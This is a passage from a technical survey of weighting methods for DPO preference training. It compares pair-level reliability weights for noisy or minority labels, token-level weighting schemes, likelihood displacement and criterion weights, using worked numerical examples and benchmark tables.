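If a share ε of labels is reversed at random, the average of this loss equals the DPO loss on the correct labels.

rDPO widens the reward gap that plain DPO learns, while cDPO narrows it. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer response A, but 20% of the labels are reversed, so A wins only 74% of the recorded comparisons. The correct gap is logit(0.9), or 2.20, but plain DPO settles at 1.05. rDPO corrects for the reversals and restores 2.20. cDPO limits the policy's confidence in any single label by softening labels that the reversals have already softened, so it settles at 0.59.

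*Provably Robust DPO* also proves a bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one and reports that rDPO beat both DPO and cDPO. rDPO needs the right value of ε, which developers rarely know.

Dr. DPO uses distributionally robust optimization, which prepares the policy for a range of datasets close to the observed one. It also does not separately estimate how reliable each label is. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compared methods on 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. Dr. DPO won 50.3% of comparisons with DPO on average, so it made almost no difference.

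### Discarding the pairs that fit worst

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) alternates between training the policy and discarding pairs. Each pair has a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to a fixed share of the number of pairs, usually 80%. The total loss is lowest when the pairs with the smallest losses have weight 1 and the rest have 0, so at 80% the method drops the fifth of the pairs that the policy fits worst.

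ROPO also changes the loss for the remaining pairs, by adding a second term, α times σ(−Δ), to the DPO loss and rescaling the sum. The push becomes

[4α / (1 + α)²] σ(−Δ) [1 + ασ(Δ)].

With α = 14, which Liang and colleagues used, this weight is 1.00 at Δ = 0, 0.59 at Δ = −2 and 0.31 at Δ = −4. The corresponding values for DPO are 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. ROPO therefore learns most from pairs where the policy favors neither response, and less from pairs where the policy contradicts the label.

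Liang and colleagues argue that the ROPO loss also makes wrong labels easier to find. They trained Llama-2-7B on Reddit summaries with some labels reversed and looked at the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. Wrong labels made up 60% of these pairs with ROPO and about 34% with DPO. Both losses fall steadily as Δ rises, so they rank the pairs in the same order for any one policy, and the difference must come from training. DPO gives the most weight to pairs whose labels contradict the policy, and once the policy has fitted a wrong label, that pair no longer has a high loss.

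With 40% of labels reversed, Llama-2-7B trained with ROPO beat the dataset's preferred summaries 79% of the time, compared with 35% for DPO. But ROPO already led by 22 points with the original labels. Those labels may contain many errors, or ROPO may help for other reasons. For example, it samples new responses from the model for each discarded pair and builds a replacement pair in which the model's response is the rejected one.

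A fixed quota can also discard good data. In Cho and colleagues' tests on Nectar, a fairly clean dataset, ROPO won only 26% of comparisons with DPO. After they reversed 30% of the labels, ROPO won 69% against DPO trained on the same data.

### Reversing labels and neutralising ties

Discarding a wrong label wastes information, since the opposite label would be right. PLC-DPO therefore divides each pair's influence among three possibilities: the label is correct, reversed or a tie. It first standardises the implicit reward gap,

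z = (Δ − running average) / running standard deviation,

and then computes three shares that add up to 1. A high z favors "correct", a low z favors "reversed", and the score for "tie" is highest at z = 0. The loss combines the DPO loss, the DPO loss with the label reversed, and a term that pulls Δ towards zero, in these proportions. Training starts with plain DPO, and later the new loss replaces it only to the extent that one possibility clearly dominates.

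Subtracting the average can make the method treat a pair as evidence of a reversed label even when the policy agrees with the label, which is questionable. For example, if the average gap is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, a pair with Δ = 0.5 has z = −1.5.

PLC-DPO had the highest average win rate against DPO across the 57 combinations, 60.5%. With 30% of labels reversed, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with PLC-DPO still won 62% of comparisons with DPO trained on the original labels, while ROPO won 57%. That test used only 80 prompts, so the difference between PLC-DPO and ROPO could be chance. In a separate test, removing PLC-DPO's option to reverse labels lowered its average win rate from 59.0% to 51.6%, while removing the tie option lowered it only to 57.6%.

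Cho and colleagues recognise that the method could confirm its own mistakes, because it uses the policy to assess the labels that train it. To check this, they compared its assessments with the scores of a separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. The share assigned to "reversed" predicted fairly well whether the reward model's scores contradicted the dataset's label. However, the same reward model was used to determine most of the win rates. If PLC-DPO tends to reverse labels that contradict this model's scores, part of its advantage may reflect the model's biases. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was used as a second judge for a 7-billion-parameter model, PLC-DPO still beat DPO, but by less, with win rates of 57% instead of 61% on AlpacaEval 2 and 61% instead of 77% on the 80 prompts.

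### A reliability weight for each pair

RW-DPO keeps most pairs exactly as they are in DPO and changes only those that the policy clearly contradicts. Each pair has a reliability weight v, the probability that its label reports the true preference and not the opposite. The recorded label then has probability

vσ(Δ) + (1 − v)σ(−Δ) = ½ + (v − ½)m,

where m is again tanh(Δ/2), the agreement between policy and label, and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. At v = 1 this is plain DPO. At v = ½ the probability is one half whatever the policy does, so the pair has no push. At v = 0 the pair trains the policy towards the opposite label.

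Without a further restriction, the method could explain away every contradiction by setting v to 0. To prevent this, it adds a penalty on u = −log v, equal to λu − u²/(2a) until u reaches aλ and constant at aλ²/2 from there on. The penalty rises steeply at first, so a small contradiction is not enough to lower v, and most weights stay at exactly 1. It then levels off, so even a complete reversal has a finite penalty, which strong evidence can outweigh.

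Training alternates between the weights and the policy:

1. Train the policy with plain DPO, with every v at 1.
2. Divide each Δ by a measure of how widely the gaps vary, one that a few extreme pairs cannot distort, and compute m from the result.
3. Update each v with a short formula that balances the likelihood of the label against the penalty.
4. Train the policy with the new weights, then return to step 2.

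The starting point matters because reversing all of a policy's rankings and changing each weight v to 1 − v leaves the likelihood unchanged. Starting from DPO and penalising low weights leads to the solution that trusts most labels.

In the language-model experiments, a pair keeps v = 1 unless the policy contradicts it by more than 0.85 units of spread. At 2 units, the first update lowers v to 0.66, and further updates bring it to 0.64. The most strongly contradicted pairs end at 0.54. The weight v is not a multiplier on DPO's push, which shrinks faster than v for a contradicted pair. At v = 0.64, at most about a quarter of the push remains, and at v = 0.54, at most 8% remains.

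### Better responses despite poor detection

The main test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs and three training runs per setting. Some labels were reversed at random before training. The Skywork reward model then compared each trained model's responses to 2,000 prompts with those of a baseline model trained with DPO on the original labels. The baseline scores 50% by definition.

| Labels reversed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
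|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO, given the true error rate | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO, given the true error rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO stayed between 53% and 55% while DPO fell steadily. As the example with 90% agreement suggests, rDPO reversed part of that drop and cDPO made it worse.

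RW-DPO achieved this even though it lowered the weight of only 30–31% of the reversed pairs, along with 11–13% of the unchanged ones. With 20% of labels reversed, in a set of 1,000 pairs it would lower the weight of about 61 of the 200 reversed pairs and about 91 of the 800 unchanged ones. Most of the pairs it down-weights are therefore unchanged.

PLC-DPO did equally well with even less accurate corrections. When the RW-DPO study applied PLC-DPO's formula to its final policies, reversed pairs received no more correction than the others. Cho and colleagues found a clear difference in their own runs, where the average "reversed" share was 0.47 for reversed pairs and 0.20 for the rest, but they measured it throughout training. By the end of two epochs, the policy may have fitted many of the wrong labels.

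The original labels may explain part of the gain. Both methods beat DPO even when no labels were reversed, and Cho and colleagues found that the Skywork model's preferences did not match 23% of the original UltraFeedback labels they checked. A method that gives these labels less weight can therefore achieve a higher win rate when Skywork is the judge. With 30% of labels reversed, RW-DPO ranked 61% of held-out pairs in the order of their labels, compared with 65% for DPO and 67% for cDPO, although cDPO's responses had the lowest win rate.

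The method also depends on how far training has gone, because a policy that has learned little is a poor basis for judging labels. With 30% of labels reversed, RW-DPO's win rate against the same two-epoch reference was only 32% after one epoch.

### What the theory leaves out

The study proves that RW-DPO can recover both the true preferences and the clearly reversed labels, even when a fixed share of labels is wrong. The proof applies to a simplified model in which the gap is a linear function of fixed features and every label is either fully reliable or fully reversed. It also requires the first DPO fit to point in the right direction, and it does not cover ties or partly reliable labels.

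The settings in the language-model runs are outside it too. At those settings v never falls below one half, so the method can reduce a wrong label's influence but not reverse it. The training procedure also updates the weights on small batches instead of the whole dataset.

In simulations, detecting wrong labels depended heavily on the size of the true gap. When wrong labels occurred only where the gap was at least 3.5, RW-DPO flagged 95% of them and less than 1% of the correct labels. But when errors followed a pattern, such as annotators favoring an irrelevant feature, the first fit could learn the pattern and make the correct labels look wrong. With 40% of labels reversed in this way, no method in the comparison recovered the true preferences.

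### Near-ties

Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025) report in *DPL* that GPT-4 rated both responses about equally in roughly 17% of UltraFeedback pairs. A known tie differs from an unreliable label because it implies that Δ should be zero, and a method has to pull it there. A label with v = ½ gives the policy no information, so other pairs can still move Δ in either direction.

DRDO, an earlier method by Nath and other colleagues, teaches the policy rewards and preferences together. DPL uses the ratings to decide what to learn from each response. If both responses are good and equally rated, DPL only raises the probability of the chosen one, as in SFT. If both are bad, it only lowers the probability of the rejected one. This avoids teaching the policy a false distinction between the parcel sentences, but DPL, like the methods based on preference strength, relies on the rater to notice a wrong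 unit.

PLC-DPO has to detect ties from the policy's behavior. Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the training pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores, and PLC-DPO then won 68.5% of comparisons with DPO trained on the same data, up from 58.3% without the added ties. Its tie option probably contributed little to this gain. The average share for "tie" was 0.094 on the equal-score pairs, compared with 0.084 on ordinary pairs, while the share for "reversed" rose from 0.127 to 0.194. In effect, the method gave ties a softer label, because the updates in the two directions partly cancel.

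### When the dissent is consistent

People who disagree with the majority can be as careful and consistent as everyone else. In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) built preference pairs from survey answers on global issues in the United States, Pakistan and South Africa, and trained two small models on them with DPO. The implicit reward gap grew for pairs that favored the most common opinion, but stayed negative and fell further for pairs that favored the least common one.

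With a 70/30 split, the ideal gap is 0.85 for majority labels and −0.85 for minority labels, so a negative gap on minority labels is not a failure by itself. Stronger evidence of failure is that the distribution of opinions the models expressed moved further from the survey results as DPO training went on.

Yao and colleagues' alternative, Group Distributional Preference Optimization, first trains the model to state each opinion as often as people in the group hold it. It then applies the DPO loss to responses conditioned on a stated opinion, so that pairs from people with different views no longer conflict. This brought the models closer to the survey results, but the method requires data on who holds which opinion.

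Reliability weights can make the problem worse. Suppose a dataset contains many similar dosing questions with one label each. On these, 80% of annotators prefer the better-formatted answer, while the other 20%, all pharmacists, prefer the one with the right unit. Under DPO, the policy settles at a gap of 1.39 in favor of the better-formatted answer, where each group's labels contribute a total push of 0.16. If the spread of gaps is 1, RW-DPO with its language-model settings lowers v for the pharmacists' labels to about 0.74, which cuts their total push to 0.04. The gap then has no point of balance and keeps growing in favor of the wrong answer as long as training continues. This happens because the weighting discounts the pharmacists' labels for disagreeing with the policy, even though they are the only informed annotators.

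ROPO could discard the pharmacists' labels entirely, since they have the highest losses and make up a fifth of these pairs. Its extra loss term also pushes the model toward complete certainty in whatever the majority prefers. Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss partly because its softer probabilities might help avoid discrimination against minorities.

### What more annotators would add

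Collecting several labels for the same pair can separate some of the explanations. If nine of ten annotators agree with a label that the policy contradicts, the pair probably reflects a preference that is hard to learn. If the nine other annotators all disagree with the original label, it is either a mistake or a minority view. An even split suggests that the two responses are about equally good or that people really disagree, and asking annotators how strongly they prefer one response can help distinguish these cases.

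Detecting a subtle preference takes many votes. If 60% of annotators prefer one response, a log-odds gap of about 0.4, it takes almost 70 annotators for the majority to pick that response 95% of the time. If 75% prefer it, nine annotators are enough.

Disagreement is common in datasets that record several opinions per pair. Cho and colleagues sorted 10,461 pairs from one such dataset, MultiPref, by how far annotators agreed. Annotators were unanimous on 42% of pairs and divided on 46%, and on the other 12% most chose a tie. PLC-DPO's average share for "tie" differed little across these three groups (0.081, 0.090 and 0.100, respectively), so the policy's behavior was a poor substitute for asking more people.

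Even with more votes on one pair, developers still can't tell a careless annotator from one with a consistent minority view. They need to know who gave each label. A careless annotator's errors should look random across pairs, and their label should often change when they see the same pair again. The pharmacists would choose the right unit each time. A single reliability score per annotator is not enough, because someone who regularly disagrees with the majority would get a low score however careful they were. Developers would have to look at what the dissenting labels have in common, and in medicine they would also have to check who is right.

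## Weights inside a pair: tokens, responses and criteria

A pair weight scales a pair's whole update, so in the dosing pair it increases the influence of "once a day" as much as that of "µg". Weights inside the pair can change the update's direction as well as its size. Developers can apply these weights to single tokens (the words or word fragments a model reads and writes), to each whole response, or to the criteria people use to judge responses.

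### One wrong token out of ten

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. DPO's implicit reward gap is therefore also a sum over tokens. Let q be the log-probability ratio of policy to reference for one token. Token-weighted DPO uses

Δ_w = β (Σ w·q over the chosen response − Σ w·q over the rejected response), with L = −log σ(Δ_w),

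where every token has its own token weight w. If all the weights are 1, this is plain DPO.

Suppose the chosen response in the dosing pair is "The usual dose is 50 µg once a day." Counting the full stop, it has ten tokens, and the unit is the sixth. The ratios of the first five tokens cancel, but those of the last four can differ between the two responses because these tokens follow different units.

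Two policies can then reach the same gap in different ways. Policy A learns the unit, raising the log-probability of "µg" by 1 and lowering that of "mg" by 2. Policy B leaves both units unchanged and lowers the log-probability of each of the four tokens after "mg" by 0.75. The table uses β = 1 and compares plain DPO with a version that gives the unit a weight of 1 and every other token a weight of 0.1.

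| | From the unit | From the last four tokens | DPO gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Policy B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |

DPO gives both policies the same loss, although policy B writes "mg" as often as it did before training. With the token weights, policy B still has a push of 0.43, compared with 0.05 for policy A, and most of policy B's next update goes to the unit.

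Token weights also change the overall strength of training. Tripling all of them triples Δ, which has the same effect as a per-pair temperature of 3. A method whose weights add up to more or less than the number of tokens therefore changes β too. A fair comparison has to separate this effect from the choice of tokens.

### Estimating the reward of each token

Preference datasets do not record which tokens mattered. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *TIS-DPO*, estimate this by comparing two opposed models. One model, π₊, leans towards chosen responses and the other, π₋, towards rejected ones. If π₊ gives a token a much higher probability than π₋ does, the token probably belongs to good responses. The weight is

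w = exp(μ · clamp(log [π₊(token) / π₋(token)], −0.5, 1.5)),

where the clamp limits the log-ratio to the stated range, and μ is 1 for chosen responses and −1 for rejected ones. Chosen tokens can have weights from 0.61 to 4.48, and rejected tokens from 0.22 to 1.65. If π₊ finds "µg" three times as likely as π₋ does, its weight is 3. If the ratio for "mg" is one third, the clamp holds its weight at 1.65.

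The exponential comes from importance sampling, which reweights data from one distribution to stand in for data from another. Liu and colleagues define an ideal dataset as one in which every next token has the same expected reward, so that no token matters more than any other. They then look for the ideal dataset closest to the real one and use the weights to make the real data stand in for it.

They tried three ways of making the opposed models. The one that takes the least compute is to give one model two opposing instructions, such as to be a harmless or a harmful assistant. Another is to fine-tune one copy on the chosen responses and one on the rejected responses. The third is to train one copy with DPO on the original labels and another with all the labels swapped.

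When LLaMA2-7B was trained on a dataset of safety preferences, a safety classifier labeled 74.4% of the responses from plain DPO safe. This rose to 75.9% with weights from instructions, 89.6% with weights from fine-tuned copies and 96.7% with weights from the DPO copies. Helpfulness scores hardly changed. The two better versions used about three times as much compute as DPO because they train two extra models. Plain DPO reached only 79.8% when run for three epochs, which took about the same compute.

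Liu and colleagues take it as evidence that their estimated weights matter that random weights lowered the share of safe responses to 21%. But they drew the random weights from between −0.5 and 1.5. Taken literally, this range makes a quarter of the weights negative, so training would penalise some tokens in good responses and reward some in bad ones. The words that GPT-4 picked out as making a response harmless had estimated weights at the 88th percentile on average, which is better evidence for the estimates.

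The estimates also have a systematic error in long responses, where weights rose with position whichever response won. Shrinking each weight by 0.5% per position raised the share of safe responses from 96.7% to 97.9%.

### Weights from what the responses share

Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, look for important tokens without an extra model. Their method, OTPO, gives more weight to content that appears in both responses. They argue that if a model answers the same question twice, the shared content is probably the answer, and the rest is more likely to be style or padding.

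OTPO represents each token by the model's internal state at that position, which reflects the context as well as the word. It then solves an optimal transport problem, which asks for the cheapest way to move weight from the tokens of one response to those of the other. If M_ij is the distance between chosen token i and rejected token j, the method finds the amounts Γ_ij that minimise

Σ Γ_ij M_ij + ε₁ Σ Γ_ij log Γ_ij + ε₂ (penalty for departing from equal token weights).

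The weight of a chosen token is the total amount moved from it, and the weight of a rejected token is the total amount moved to it. OTPO then rescales the weights so that those in each response sum to the number of tokens in the shorter response. Calculating the weights adds little compute to training.

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts, OTPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.1% to 53.4%. About 85% of this gain came from rescaling both responses to the same total weight, since a version that did only this, with the weight spread evenly over tokens, reached 52.6%. Gains in three other combinations of model and dataset ranged from 0.5 to 1.7 points. The raw win rate on UltraFeedback fell from 51.5% to 47.6%, partly because the answers became shorter, and accuracy on the GSM8K word problems fell from 75.0% with DPO to 70.5%.

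OTPO is poorly suited to the dosing pair. The first five tokens have identical internal states in the two responses, so they are the easiest to match and gain weight. Their contributions still cancel if both copies have the same weight, so the extra weight doesn't affect the gap. Because the total weight is fixed, the unit must lose some. If its weight falls to 0.5, policy A's gap shrinks from 3 to 1.5. The argument for giving shared content more weight applies when both responses contain the right answer and differ in presentation, which is the opposite of the dosing pair.

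### Weights from influence on the model's prediction

TI-DPO, which Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, measures how strongly each token affects the policy's own output. It runs the policy over a response and takes the score of the most likely token at the last step. It then calculates how sensitive that score is to the embedding of each earlier token. The weights are

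w = λ × (share of total sensitivity) + (1 − λ) × (bell curve over positions),

with λ between 0 and 1. The bell curve peaks in the middle of the response, to offset models' tendency to neglect text in the middle. TI-DPO adds a second loss, which has the policy generate a new response and penalises it unless this response is closer to the chosen one than to the rejected one.

In an example about a headache, TI-DPO gave "promptly" and "avoid" weights of 1.00 and 0.92 in the good answer, and "painkillers" and "casually" weights of 0.91 and 1.00 in the bad one. Averaged over three models and six benchmarks, TI-DPO scored 62.3, compared with 61.1 for TIS-DPO and 57.7 for DPO. When Yang and colleagues made all the weights equal, a 3-billion-parameter model scored lower in all six categories they tested. They acknowledge that the method requires more computation during training, since it needs extra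 gradient calculations and newly generated responses.

The sensitivity calculation never uses the preference label. It shows which tokens influence the prediction at the end of a response, but those tokens didn't necessarily make the response better or worse. The bell curve doesn't depend on the preference either. In the ten-token dosing example, the unit is close to the middle and gets 98% of the curve's maximum. If the unit were the tenth token, it would get 20%.

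### When people can name the wrong words

Developers sometimes know exactly which words they want to remove. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (Banerjee et al., 2024) studies models that write chest X-ray reports. Such a model may write that a shadow has "not changed since the previous examination" although it has seen only one image. It learned the phrase from real reports, written by radiologists who had earlier images to compare.

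In their preference pairs, the rejected report mentions earlier examinations and the chosen one does not. Tokens that mention an earlier examination have a weight of 1, and all other tokens share a weight γ between 0 and 1. Anyone who reads the report can check these weights, unlike weights computed from a gradient or a ratio between two models.

At γ = 1, this is plain DPO. At γ = 0, a chosen report with no mention of earlier examinations contributes nothing to the loss, so training lowers the probability of the marked phrases but gives no guidance on what to write instead. Values in between give some guidance. Across the study's experiments, DPO training reduced the number of lines with invented earlier examinations by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8, while measures of clinical accuracy remained stable.

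The weights work here because the error has a recognisable form. A search for units could mark "µg" and "mg" in the same way, but no list of phrases could cover every possible mistake in a medical answer.

### When the chosen response becomes less likely

Likelihood displacement, the fall in both responses' probabilities that Pang and colleagues suspected, can be large. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses both start with a log-probability of −20 and end at −25 and −35, respectively. The log-ratio gap grows from 0 to 10, but the chosen response becomes about 150 times less likely. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be better or worse than both.

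Liu and colleagues saw this during training on summaries of Reddit posts, when DPO's implicit rewards fell for both chosen and rejected responses. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, cite several earlier studies with the same finding and note that the problem is worst when the two responses differ in only a few tokens, as in the dosing pair.

The gradient shows when it occurs. Let g_c and g_r be the directions in which the parameters would have to move to raise the log-probability of the chosen and the rejected response. A small step of plain gradient descent moves the parameters along g_c − g_r, and so changes the log-probability of the chosen response in proportion to

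‖g_c‖² − g_c·g_r.

The first term, ‖g_c‖², is the gain from raising the probability of the chosen response, and the second, g_c·g_r, is the loss from lowering the probability of a rejected response that depends on the same parameters. If the first is 1 and the second is 1.3, the chosen response becomes less likely.

Separate coefficients for the two responses can change whether the chosen response's log-probability rises or falls, which a single pair weight cannot do because it multiplies both terms equally. With a coefficient a on the chosen log-ratio and b on the rejected one, the change in that log-probability is proportional to a‖g_c‖² − b g_c·g_r. In the example, setting a = 1 and b = 0.5 changes this expression from −0.3 to +0.35.

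However, unequal coefficients stop shared tokens from cancelling. A policy C that raises the log-probability of each of the first five tokens in the dosing pair by 0.4, and changes nothing else, is more likely to begin "The usual dose is 50" but no better at choosing the unit. Its DPO gap is zero. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, its gap is 5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1, so the policy lowers the loss by making the shared opening more likely.

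An added SFT term addresses the fall more directly. The loss becomes

L = −log σ(Δ) − κ log π_θ(y_c | x),

where κ sets the size of the term. It adds κ∇log π_θ(y_c | x) to each step, and unlike DPO's push, this does not fade as Δ grows. The term therefore keeps protecting the chosen response late in training, but it also keeps training the policy to copy that response, including any faults in it. wDPO, the weighted loss for medical calculation, uses an adaptive version of the term.

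Keeping the chosen response's likelihood from falling does not necessarily produce better answers. Li and colleagues tested RPO, a DPO variant with an SFT term, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with HelpSteer2 prompts. Its length-controlled win rate was 27.4%, compared with 27.9% for DPO. A fall in the chosen response's likelihood may do little harm if the probability moves to other good answers. In the dosing pair, it could move to a dose that neither response gives.

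Liu and colleagues plotted the weighted reward of chosen responses for TIS-DPO, and it rose during training while DPO's reward fell. This suggests that the token weights also help, but the weighted reward can rise even if the response as a whole becomes less likely. For example, if a token with weight 4 gains 1 in log-probability and three tokens with weight 0.6 lose 1 each, the weighted sum rises by 2.2 and the plain sum falls by 2.

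### Penalising only the tokens that conflict

GAW-PO applies the same gradient argument to single tokens. The direction g_r is a sum over the rejected tokens, so g_c·g_r splits into one term per token. A positive term means that penalising the token also makes the chosen response less likely, and a negative term means that penalising it helps. Dutulescu and colleagues reduce the weights of tokens with positive terms and leave the chosen tokens at 1. They calculate the weights once, before training:

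1. They attach a small set of extra parameters to the model and use it only to measure gradients, since measuring them over all parameters would cost too much.
2. They compute the direction g_c for each chosen response, scaling up tokens that the model already predicts confidently so that surprising tokens do not dominate. They also average these directions over the whole dataset.
3. For each rejected token, they take the inner product of its gradient with the pair's own direction and with the average direction, and keep the larger of the two as the score s.
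4. They set w = σ(−s/s_max), where s_max is the largest absolute score in that response.

Since s/s_max lies between −1 and 1, the weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73. A token that neither helps nor conflicts gets 0.5, and even the most harmful token keeps less than three quarters of its DPO penalty. GAW-PO therefore also acts like a low coefficient on the whole rejected response. To check for this effect, Dutulescu and colleagues tested random weights and equal weights with the same mean, and both did worse than the gradient-based weights.

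The method would usually identify the wrong unit without medical knowledge. "µg" and "mg" compete for the same position, so raising the probability of one tends to lower the other's, and their gradients conflict. Suppose the model gives "mg" a probability of 0.6, "µg" 0.3 and "micrograms" 0.1. If we consider only the model's output scores, the inner product of the gradients for "µg" and "mg" is the sum of all squared probabilities minus the probabilities of those two tokens. Here it is 0.46 − 0.9 = −0.44, so "mg" keeps more of its penalty than a neutral token does.

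The result reverses if the model puts most of its probability on another token. With 0.8 on "tablets" and 0.1 on each unit, the inner product is 0.66 − 0.2 = +0.46. Both units now compete mainly with "tablets", so their gradients partly align and the method protects "mg". This can happen when the model is least likely to give the correct answer.

Dutulescu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 209,000 pairs and compared several token-weighting methods on 11 benchmarks, with three runs each. AAO, one of the methods in the table, lowers the weights of tokens that have a close match in the other response. Among the benchmarks, BBH tests reasoning, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions.

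| | Average of 11 | MATH | BBH | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.9 | 67.7 | 44.4 | 20.3 | 31.5 |
| DPO | 41.0 | 68.7 | 45.5 | 21.4 | 33.3 |
| TIS-DPO | 41.3 | 69.4 | 45.3 | 21.9 | 34.1 |
| TI-DPO | 40.9 | 69.3 | 45.1 | 21.2 | 31.6 |
| AAO | 40.5 | 68.6 | 44.9 | 20.9 | 30.9 |
| GAW-PO | 42.0 | 70.4 | 49.8 | 24.8 | 29.8 |

GAW-PO had the best average, but its gain over DPO was only 1 point and came mainly from BBH and LiveCodeBench. On the other nine benchmarks, the average gain was 0.3 points, and its GPQA score was lower than before preference training. The earlier methods did much worse here than in their own papers. TI-DPO had beaten DPO by 4.6 points in its own paper but finished slightly below it here. TIS-DPO beat DPO by 0.3 points, although its large gains had been in safety, which these benchmarks do not test.

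GAW-PO's advantage over DPO was much larger with a small β. DPO performed best at about β = 0.02 and lost almost all of its ability at 0.002. GAW-PO reached its highest average, 47.8, at 0.002, and that score was higher than DPO's best at any β tested. At β = 0.002, reaching Δ = 2 requires a log-ratio gap of 1,000, so DPO keeps lowering the probability of everything in the rejected response, including correct steps and ordinary grammar. Much of the benefit of these token weights may therefore come from making stronger training safe, which a comparison at the usual β of 0.1 would not show.

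Calculating the weights took 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for a training run, so the first run takes about two and a half times as much compute as DPO. Developers who reuse the weights for ten runs use about 16% more compute in total.

### Weights on criteria

One response can be more helpful and the other safer, and a single label hides the conflict. The multi-dimensional listwise method of Sun, Wang and colleagues keeps the criteria apart until training. For each criterion k, a distribution p_k gives the probability that each response is the best by that criterion. The target is a weighted average,

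p(y) = Σ λ_k p_k(y),

where the criterion weights λ_k are non-negative and add up to 1. The policy's implicit rewards define its own distribution over the same responses, and training brings this closer to the target. The method can rank a whole list of responses at once. With two responses, it is DPO with a soft label.

Suppose response A is blunt but complete, and response B leaves out a dangerous detail. A wins with probability 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.1 on safety. Weighting the two criteria equally gives A a target probability of 0.45, which slightly favors B. If the weights are 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, the target is 0.66 and the policy learns to prefer A. Developers can therefore change the balance without collecting new labels.

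A fixed set of weights has to suit every prompt. If a dangerous answer has a preference probability of 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.05 for safety, safety needs a weight above 0.47 to reverse the preference. When two answers to a harmless question are equally safe, the safety probability is 0.5, and the same weight reduces a helpfulness preference of 0.9 to a target of about 0.71. The policy therefore learns less about helpfulness on prompts where safety was never in doubt. Letting the weights depend on the prompt would avoid this, but would require a way to identify dangerous prompts.

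Criterion weights also do not locate the fault within a response. TIS-DPO can combine criterion and token weights, because the instructions for its opposed models can name a criterion. The outputs of a "harmless" and a "harmful" assistant will diverge on different tokens than those of a "helpful" and an "unhelpful" one. The version that uses these instructions was the weakest in the safety tests, but it did better on responses the model had generated itself, where 68.3% were safe, compared with 49.8% for DPO.

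### Where token weights miss the fault

A weighting method can mark the wrong token. TIS-DPO sets its token weights with two opposed models, which are trained on the same labels as the policy. If those models learn that good medical answers sound cautious but never learn the right unit, the weights will favor "consult your doctor" over "µg". Errors that spread are also hard to locate. When a solution adds the wrong number in its second line, every later line can follow correctly from that mistake, so marking the wrong final answer teaches the policy little about the cause. Step-DPO, a method for mathematical reasoning, targets the first wrong step instead, but it needs a person or a strong model to find that step.

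AAO compares the model's input embeddings, which do not depend on context, so it can miss differences in how two responses use the same words. For example, if one response is "Take the tablet, not the syrup" and the other is "Take the syrup, not the tablet", every word has a perfect match in the other response and looks unimportant. Dutulescu and colleagues give a similar example from arithmetic, in which the wrong number in one solution appears elsewhere in the correct one.

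Another problem is that common words given zero weight drop out of Δ, so changes in their probabilities do not affect the loss. The policy can then become worse at ordinary wording or arithmetic while the weighted loss improves.

**The fault is an omission.** In the painkiller pair, only the chosen answer warns of a dangerous interaction. Every sentence in the rejected answer may be true, so no token in it deserves a penalty, except perhaps the marker that ends the response too early. The weight therefore has to go to the warning. OTPO is likely to give the warning a low weight, because it resembles nothing in the rejected answer and is hard to match. GAW-PO gives every chosen token a weight of 1, including those in the warning. TIS-DPO can raise the warning's weight, but only if its opposed models have learned from other pairs that such warnings matter.

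Finding the right tokens does not show whether they are important. In the phrasing pair, "arrive" and "receive" conflict as clearly as "µg" and "mg", so GAW-PO could give them similar weights. Token weights distribute a pair's influence among its tokens, but the pair still needs a weight or a soft label to set how much influence it has.

### Rewriting a response instead

Developers can also edit the pair to reduce irrelevant differences. BMC, which Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, has a language model revise the rejected response, using the chosen one as a guide. The revised version becomes the new chosen response. It keeps the rejected response's structure and wording where they were acceptable, so most of the remaining differences are relevant. This also raises the ratio of quality difference to textual distance, which DCRM measures.

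Rewriting handles omissions better than token weights do. An editor can insert the warning into the answer that lacked it, and everything before the warning then cancels in Δ. Rewriting helps less with the off-topic pair, because turning a history of poultry farming into cooking instructions means replacing the whole text.

The result depends on the editor, an objection Li and colleagues make to APO, another method that rewrites responses with an external model. If the editor overlooks a wrong unit, both versions will contain it. Its contribution to Δ then cancels, and the model can no longer learn anything about the dose from the pair, whatever weights the developers choose later.

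Successful rewriting leaves the two responses nearly identical, which also raises the risk of likelihood displacement. The rewritten pairs may therefore need an SFT term or a lower coefficient on the rejected response more than the original pairs did.

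## Keeping weights stable and testing whether they help

Raw reward gaps and rating differences are rarely usable as weights. They can be negative, a few can be enormous, and their average can be far from 1. Each of these problems changes training in ways unrelated to which pairs matter, which also makes it harder to tell whether the weights helped.

### From a score to a weight

Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs have a weight of 10 and the other 900 have a weight of 1. The mean weight is 1.9, so under plain gradient descent these weights also raise the learning rate by 90%. Dividing every weight by 1.9 removes this side effect and leaves weights of 5.26 and 0.53.

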